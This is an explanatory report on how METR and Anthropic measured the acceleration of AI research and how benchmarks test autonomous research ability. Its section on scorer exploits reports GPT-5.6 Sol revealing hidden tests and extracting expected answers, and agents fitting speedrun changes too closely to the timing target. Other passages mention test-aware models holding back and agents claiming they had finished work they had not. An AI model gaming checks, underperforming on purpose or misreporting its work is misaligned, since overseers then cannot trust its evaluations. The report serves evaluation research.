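For example, Anthropic's published figures show that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview then scored about 5.8 points above that trend, which is roughly five months of progress at the earlier pace. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about one point above the trend, or about four weeks of progress.

If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the trend line and both newer models came two months later, the old trend would have added 2.3 points in that time. Mythos Preview scored 8.1 points higher than Opus 4.6, which would be 3.6 times the old pace, and Opus 4.7 scored 3.3 points higher, which would be 1.4 times. Both comparisons are weak evidence, because a single model can land above the line by luck or if the company spent unusually heavily on training it.

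An analyst needs several models from after the suspected change, and can then fit a line that is allowed to bend:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T) + ε

Here t is the date in years, T is the date of the bend, and ε is the scatter of individual models. The slope is b before the bend and b + c after it, so the pace changes by a factor of (b + c) / b. If b is 13.6, the pace doubles when c is also 13.6.

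Detecting a doubling in the pace of progress takes time. Suppose the old slope is known, models typically fall about two points above or below the trend, and an analyst fits a separate line to the newer models. With three models spread over the first six months of doubled progress, the 95% interval for the new pace would run from about 1.2 to 2.8 times the old pace. With six models spread over a year, it would run from about 1.7 to 2.3. A company that waited for the narrower interval would learn of the doubling a year after it began, and the research behind those models would have happened even earlier.

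Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its filings for its stock-market listing. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company warned in the first version, on 26 October, that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, Anthropic added that this had already occurred.

"Twice as fast" here means twice as many index points a year. The worked example in Anthropic's policy instead uses effective compute, which grows ninefold in a normal year. The two measures give the same result only if each ninefold increase in effective compute adds the same number of index points for strong models as for weak ones.

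### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, after working with the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, quoted by thezvi, its staff could see AECI scores for internal models, along with sample tasks, and data on compute, staffing, and how much more efficient training had become. They also had code counts, spending on AI agents over time, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own.

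The staff interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive to share. METR's researchers met often with the two Anthropic employees they believed knew the most about measuring acceleration.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. However, AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, and it can only do this kind of work if that access continues.

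In return for access, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the key evidence from METR's report of about 100 pages, but METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch translated into German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for such an important question.

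In the main published result, AECI scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate was close to 13.6 points a year, the new one is about 26, with an interval of about 20 to 38. An Associated Press story on NewsBreak (2026) quotes METR's simpler version of this result, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

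METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range expresses the researchers' beliefs after weighing everything they saw, although thezvi calls it a confidence interval. It is wider than the interval for the AECI because it also reflects doubts that can't be resolved by fitting a line, such as whether the index tracks the right abilities. Team members disagreed with one another, and they were even less certain about broader and vaguer tasks.

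The result surprised people who had thought hard about the question. METR's team had considered a marked acceleration unlikely because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on ever more compute. Greenblatt, according to thezvi, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Rodriguez reports in the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

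### Which models are on the chart

Anthropic's estimates rose through the autumn. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, gave an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

The Indian Express lists these as Model 2, whose training ended in July, Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). In thezvi's view, the internal models rule out the argument that Mythos was a single step up and the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks one could still argue this from the public models alone.

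The philosopher Toby Ord accepts part of the argument for a jump. According to Rodriguez, Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A jump and a steeper slope look alike at first but differ over time. If ability jumped by 5.8 points and the slope stayed the same, later models will stay 5.8 points above the old line. If the slope doubled, the gap will grow by 13.6 points every year.

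An analyst can separate a one-time jump from a faster pace by adding a term to the equation that lifts every model from Mythos onwards by the same amount. When Ord allows for a jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. A rough calculation with Anthropic's published figures gives a similar answer. At 1.9 times the old pace, a year's gain is about 26 points. If 5.8 of those came from a single jump, the other 20 amount to about 1.5 times the old pace.

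| Estimate | Pace, compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5x |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7x |
| METR, AECI with newer unreleased models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Ord, allowing for a jump at Mythos | About 1.4x |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2x (1.3x or 3x would not surprise it) |

Ord's correction is reasonable, but it is fair only if it is also applied to the older models. Earlier large training runs presumably brought jumps too, which are included in the old slope. Removing the jump from the recent year alone would make the acceleration look too small. It would take several more models to tell whether the gap from the old line is still growing.

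An analyst who adds unreleased models also has to date every model in the same way, because a company may finish training a model months before releasing it. If a chart used the end of training for internal models and the release date for public ones, a model held back for three months would appear about 3.4 points further above the old line just because of how it was dated.

### How firm the steeper slope is

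METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods and other sets of benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version still showed progress at around twice the old pace, according to Rodriguez. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one odd score. However, the versions all share a problem, because they all compare Anthropic's recent models with the same earlier period.

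METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, an ordinary year afterwards would look like an acceleration. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with rivals' models instead of its own older ones, which gives some support to this worry. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. A company that is catching up can copy ideas others have found, so its measured progress can speed up without AI doing any more of the research.

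Outsiders can check part of this with public scores. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did so expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, and Rodriguez reports that he was convinced by it instead. But outsiders cannot repeat the analysis with Models 2 to 4, which raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

The AECI also concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, such as coding problems with tests. Progress on research with no clear right answer could be slower. But METR notes that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. In mathematics, for example, AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, while growth in Anthropic's mathematics scores has not sped up much.

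METR lists two more reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and AI may soon take over more research tasks and speed up progress further. An average over the past year would be slow to reflect either change.

Judging by the public evidence, Anthropic's models are likely improving faster than before. Ord's figure and the bottom of METR's interval are both well above 1. The evidence for a full doubling is weaker, because it depends on unreleased models and on how one treats Mythos. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic left unredacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Outsiders can give METR's judgment some weight, because it comes from careful people who saw the data,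 but they cannot check it.

### Whether AI caused it

A steeper line could come from hiring, more chips, better data or a lucky discovery. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Anthropic trains with more compute every year, but it also did so before October 2025. If training compute had tripled every year, both before and after that date, it would have added about the same number of points each year, and the line would have stayed straight.

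Growth in compute would bend the line only if that growth sped up. If larger training runs account for a third of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, going from threefold to ninefold growth a year would raise the overall pace by only a third. Ord's objection is compatible with steady growth, because compute can follow a trend over several years and still arrive in large jumps, one of which can make the line look steep over a particular twelve months.

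METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of today's acceleration. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace, other factors account for 20% of the increase, and without AI it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. AI would then be making progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR says the 80% estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

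Some of the supporting evidence is public. Several Anthropic researchers told METR that AI had sped up their area a great deal. One said that colleagues had found promising directions because they "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Staff also described early signs of AI doing major research on its own in several parts of the training process, but said it still speeds up research mainly by assisting people. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research work by August, under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year.

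Rodriguez also argues from timing, since the acceleration began around October 2025, about when Claude became good enough to write code alone for hours. This argument is weakened because METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic was also fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up came from factors other than AI, though it described its models as a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. If both are right, AI was not the main cause when the acceleration began, so the timing explains little.

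The better argument for AI as the cause is that the faster pace has lasted a whole year. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a single breakthrough could start an acceleration, but METR doubts that they would sustain it that long. AI's contribution has grown over the same period, so it could have kept the pace up as other causes faded. Still, some breakthroughs take more than a year to exploit fully, and an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic made one of those.

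The public evidence for what caused the acceleration is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it happened. It consists of staff impressions, a disputed coincidence and METR's word. Evidence about the cause is also what Anthropic has most reason to keep private. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that showing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is concerned about.

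### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report. She works backwards through the model of labour and compute, asking how much AI must be helping researchers if it has really doubled the pace of progress.

She first separates better algorithms from larger training runs. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, that progress has to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

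Next, she assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, research progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so the company needs 4 to 9 times the labour to go 2 to 3 times as fast.

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose that at the old pace, each year's improvements took 1.5 times as much effort as the previous year's, and the company hired enough people to keep up. After a year at double the pace, it has used up two years' worth of ideas, so the effort needed has grown by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. Hiring covers one factor of 1.5, and AI has to supply the other. If a labour uplift of 6 was enough to double progress at the start of the year, the company needs 9 by the end to hold the same pace. Her own estimate of the uplift needed, after this step, is about 10.

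By this she means a serial acceleration, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

Greenblatt's formula gives a much lower number, partly because it leaves out the third step. Under the formula, doubling the pace of progress requires a labour acceleration of 5.3. If AI makes progress only 1.67 times as fast, as METR's 80% figure suggests, a labour acceleration of 3.5 is enough. The rest of the gap to 10 depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how long AI has been the main cause of the faster pace. There is little public evidence about either. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain.

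Cotra also notes that her estimate agrees surprisingly well with the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. The polls are weak evidence, so this agreement adds little, and her method could easily have produced 4 or 20. Measuring the pace directly avoids asking people about their productivity, but calculating the uplift from it still requires choosing the same doubtful exponents as before.

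### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's policy sets its second threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. In the August Risk Report, the company wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR reviewed this part of the report with access to the private version, and calculated that the private figures imply a factor of 1.97.

The public statement was true, but few readers would have guessed that the number was 1.97, so close to the threshold of 2. METR's uncertainty is large enough that the difference has no practical meaning. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

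Anthropic's position changed quickly in November. In a filing on 2 November, the company said that it might imminently meet the threshold and that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. Four days later, Cotra argued from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In another amendment filed on 10 November, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

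The last two statements can both be true because the system card is about one model, while the threshold concerns progress across models. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, as well as one it observes. Cotra and Anthropic now agree that the company has met the threshold, but she relies on the acceleration METR measured, while the company relies on a forecast.

Whether the measured acceleration is enough depends on the baseline. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic made before AI contributed much, while METR compares it with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's fastest sustained progress was 20% faster than the pace in METR's baseline period, METR's acceleration figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6 under the policy's baseline.

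The policy also requires twice the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times its old level, a strict reading would require 2.4 times the old pace, which is more than METR's central estimate. But the policy says that automation has to explain only a substantial part of the doubling, which suggests that other causes may contribute the rest. On that looser reading, twice the old pace is enough. Anthropic has not said which reading it used.

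A forecast of a doubling is easier to defend. Progress is already close to the threshold, AI is taking on more of the research, and METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next twelve months. METR wasn't confident about the lack of bottlenecks, because its view had changed several times during the assessment. Another question under the policy is whether continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration, and the same evidence suggests it would.

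Still, outsiders can't check the forecast itself, because the filing doesn't identify the future models, the acceleration Anthropic expects from them or the date. Forecasts for future models were also among the evidence that METR could not share. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its policy. Anthropic repeated in the Mythos 5.2 card that it would publish more on trends in acceleration. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

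Anthropic says it is still evaluating the decision's implications. Under its policy for this stage, the company plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search those records for dangerous behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that, in the filing of 2 November, the company said it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. It was considering changing its policy to keep people in control of that work.

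## What autonomous research capability means and how benchmarks test it

Even a doubled pace of progress doesn't show that a model could do the research alone. Evaluators test that directly by giving agents research tasks. Whether a model passes depends on the scope of the task, the help the agent gets, its budget of time and compute, and who judges the work, and changing any one of these can reverse the result.

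### The same model under different settings

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Everyone uses the same eight chips, and training ends when the model's predictions reach a fixed level of accuracy. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. In July 2026, METR (2026) reported on attempts by six AI models to speed up the record code from March. Each model worked alone for up to five days and could spend up to $10,000, including the cost of its experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster.

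Whether Opus 4.8 passed depends on the scope of the task. It found a real improvement, but it did not match everything contributors found between March and July, because the July record was still faster. Scope also includes the kind of work and how long it would take a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's coding agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. They succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Anthropic's and Google's thresholds have a much wider scope than any of these tasks.

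METR's software also reminded the agents to continue until they had used up a large allowance of text, because agents often announce that they have finished when they haven't tried very hard. It seems fair to call the work autonomous despite these reminders, because they contained no ideas about training, unlike a hint about which part of the code was slow. An agent also hasn't solved a problem alone if it remembers how people solved it. In other runs, METR started from a much older record, when training took five minutes, and found that the models' training data had contaminated the results.

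The budget can also reverse the result. METR estimates that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. By that estimate, Opus 4.8 matched people at about $3,300. With $10,000, people should gain about 4%, far more than Opus 4.8 would.

The 1.5% gain was measured by timing. The contest's maintainer also reviewed the changes and would have accepted those responsible for roughly 60% of the gain, or about 0.9%. With a pass mark of 1%, Opus 4.8 passes on the timed result but fails if only the changes the maintainer would have accepted are counted.

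### RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published in November 2024, is the classic example of a test that fixes all four settings. It has seven machine-learning engineering tasks. In one, the agent must speed up a piece of chip code. In another, it runs small experiments to predict the best settings for a training run too large to try. In a third, it must build a language model without using division or exponentiation, which such models normally need.

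The researchers had 61 human experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at the same tasks. A program scored every solution on a scale where the starting code gets 0 and a strong solution the researchers prepared gets 1. If the starting code takes 400 seconds to run and the researchers' solution takes 200, a simple linear scale would give 0.75 to a solution that takes 250 seconds and 1.1 to one that takes 180. This scoring method gives credit for partial progress and makes it possible to average results across tasks with different units. The experts made some progress in 82% of their attempts and matched or beat the researchers' solution in 24%.

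When people and agents each had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, people were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. But the 32-hour scores are the best results from several shorter attempts, such as four people working eight hours each, so they don't show what one person could do in a week.

The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, which matters most when time is short. A person might spend much of the first two hours reading the code. But people gained more from extra time, perhaps because they could use what they learned from one experiment to choose a better one. PaperBench, a 2025 OpenAI test in which agents try to reproduce the results of published papers, showed the same pattern, with agents ahead only when time was short.

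Both results are old, and models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic has tracked the improvement with a similar task, in which each new model is given code that trains a small language model and tries to make that code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

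A 52-fold gain is possible only if the starting code leaves a lot to improve. The NanoGPT speedrun looks like a very similar task, but people had already made training more than thirty times as fast, and Opus 4.8 gained only 1.5%. The gap between the two results fits METR's view that agents may find good solutions to many textbook problems without being able to improve an algorithm that experts have already optimized. The 1.5% result is more relevant to a company's threshold, since the company's own training code has had years of expert attention.

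### The time horizon

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because each has its own scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed a common unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks on which the model has a 50% chance of success.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures this. Its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and include those from RE-Bench. For most of them, METR pays skilled people to try the task and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

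chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. If t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6:

| Time a person takes | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
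| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the model's 50% horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2, or −1.2, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 0.30), or 77%. The model's 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon would be about 18 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short.

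The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance at every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

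METR times skilled people who are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that in March 2025, horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were about 50 times shorter than in other fields but were growing at a similar rate.

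| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

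*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update for METR by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on tasks that require judgement.

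The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times could matter. An error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. But if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, the growth rate could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

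Equal growth in the time horizon doesn't always mean equal growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls in that easier range, so the later gains reflect a larger increase in ability than a straight line on METR's chart suggests.

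### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon is measured by scoring each attempt as a success or a failure, without fixing how much an agent may spend. METR devised the expenditure horizon to address both problems. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement on a task where progress is a matter of degree, such as making training faster. The agent would achieve more than the person only on a smaller budget.

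METR needs to know how much people achieve for a given amount of money. Public contests help because a long record of contributions gives a rough idea of how much human work each gain took (METR, 2026). For the NanoGPT speedrun, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six improvements that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%.

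METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every contribution from the code and discussion. This gave 10 hours for each 1%, but Opus 4.6 tended to miss time spent on ideas that failed. One contributor reported 40 hours for a change that Opus 4.6 estimated at 7. METR multiplied the estimates by 1.58 to match what the contributors reported, which gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

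On the human line, the gain is then 1% for every $2,500 spent. Opus 4.8 met that line at $3,300, with a gain of about 1.3%, and GPT-5.5 met it at $2,300, with a gain of about 0.9%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of $0, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR timed their code again.

Those gains had come from noise. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the code, and training times vary slightly from run to run. If each measurement is typically half a per cent too fast or too slow, the luckiest of the 650 versions will look about 1.5% faster even if none is better than the original. METR therefore reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times.

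The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human labour costs less than METR estimates, both horizons fall to nearly zero and GPT-5.5 comes out slightly ahead. METR thinks its estimate is more likely too low, because it omits earlier research and time spent discussing ideas, and a higher estimate would make the agents look better. Even so, a horizon of a few thousand dollars is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of labour that METR estimates people have put into the contest, and METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had little effect on the contest's progress.

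An agent can beat a person for $1,000 and still not be worth running ten times. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches will strip them faster than a person, but there will be no apples left within its reach on a second run. The person is slower but can reach higher. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", although he liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how data reaches the chips.

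This also explains why agents can look both very cheap and too expensive. Redwood Research calculates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. Anthropic's condition that AI cost no more than five times as much as its staff is therefore easy to meet for work agents can do, but for work they can't do, spending more may not help at all. If agents' gains stopped tailing off faster than people's, people might never overtake them. METR says that if this happened across all of AI research, the research would count as automated by many definitions.

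METR's setup probably made the agents look more expensive than they had to be. They had constant access to 32 chips and ran many wasteful experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR doubts that a less wasteful setup would raise the horizons much, because the agents had mostly run out of good ideas. The choice of models is a bigger limitation, since METR hadn't tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, all of which were already out, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes.

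### When models run out of hard tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. When a model solves nearly every task, the benchmark is saturated, and the results set a lower limit on the model's ability but hardly any upper limit. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

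The logistic curve shows why. Suppose a test's longest tasks take people eight hours, there are 20 of them, and the slope is again 0.6. A model with a 16-hour horizon should solve about 13 of them, and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 15. Doubling the horizon therefore adds about two solved tasks, and one task with a broken scoring program could hide half of that gain or falsely create half of it.

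Opus 4.6's horizon was about twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was almost exactly on the old trend. 80% horizons depend more on shorter tasks, of which METR has plenty, so part of the apparent leap was probably noise.

METR can add longer tasks, as it did in November, but it also has to find out how long people take to complete them. If three experts each spend 40 hours on a task at $150 an hour, timing that task costs $18,000. For some tasks, METR already uses experts' estimates instead, which are less reliable than measured times.

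A task without a maximum score avoids part of the problem. In Anthropic's training-code task, for example, scores can go well above a 52-fold gain. But comparing AI with people on this task requires knowing how long a person would take to reach the same result, and an estimate for a fourfold gain doesn't help much in judging a 52-fold gain.

### When agents exploit the scorer

An automatic scorer checks only what its programmers anticipated, so an agent may find a way to score well without doing the task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted early versions of its work that contained code to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

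METR has to decide how to count such attempts. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR discards the four tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol the choice made an enormous difference:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
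| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

The last figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. That interval is so wide because discarding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

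METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as success is clearly wrong if the aim is to measure research ability, because a model that steals an answer hasn't shown it can find one. Counting cheating as failure is better, but may understate what a model could do if it had no way to cheat. It also depends on catching every case, which METR tries to do with AI models, keyword searches and human reviewers. METR instead relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

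Some exploits are subtler than stealing an answer. In the speedrun, Opus 4.8 stopped training at the first check where the model reached the required accuracy, and GPT-5.5 froze part of the model just before training ended. The maintainer said that freezing parts of a model late in training can be reasonable, but he rejected both changes because the agents had fitted them too closely to this one target. Both would have counted as progress if time were the only criterion. Each produced an apparent speed-up of roughly half a per cent, which is a large share of gains this small.

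### When testers get too little out of a model

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. Testers can also make a model look less capable than it is by giving it poor tools, poor instructions or too small a budget. Underestimating a model is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test, because a company may conclude that the model can't do research when it only failed under the test's conditions.

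METR tries to prevent this before each time-horizon measurement. It first runs the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the agent software that suits it best, and fixes failures unrelated to ability, such as a tool that returns errors. The main measurement uses a separate, larger set of tasks, so that METR doesn't tune its software to the tasks it scores. Afterwards, METR checks whether the model's token budget was large enough, since an agent that runs out halfway through a task may have been about to solve it.

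Small changes in the setup can affect how agents work. In earlier speedrun tests, each agent had one machine with eight chips and had to wait for its experiments to finish. With four machines, it could run experiments side by side. METR found that agents with four machines used up their budget for the AI model's own work about twice as fast and seemed to try slightly more ambitious experiments.

Testers can avoid choosing too small a budget by raising it until the score stops improving, but METR (2026) points out that this gives no definite answer for a model whose score never levels off. In the speedrun, newer models such as GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were still improving after thousands of dollars, though each doubling of the budget added only about the same small gain. Testers should therefore publish the whole curve of scores against spending, since a single score at $500 would have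 missed some of what these models could do.

Outside testers often have little time to draw out a new model's abilities. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested the model for ten business days. It ran five tasks, including a limited-budget version of the speedrun, and called the evaluation preliminary.

More time and better tools might not raise a model's score if it does worse on purpose. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi worries that a model that knows it is being tested might hold back, and expects this awareness to make tests more misleading over time.

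## What a benchmark score shows about real research and about uplift

Even when an agent neither cheats nor holds back, its benchmark score mostly measures work whose results a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests or making a model train faster. No program can check whether a research question was worth asking, or whether an experiment answered it.

### Two unpublished papers

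*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on that kind of work, using the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data receives data unlike its training data. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

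The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, time on rented chips, and access to the web. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People patched a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but the agents did all the research engineering. Nine of the 11 collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

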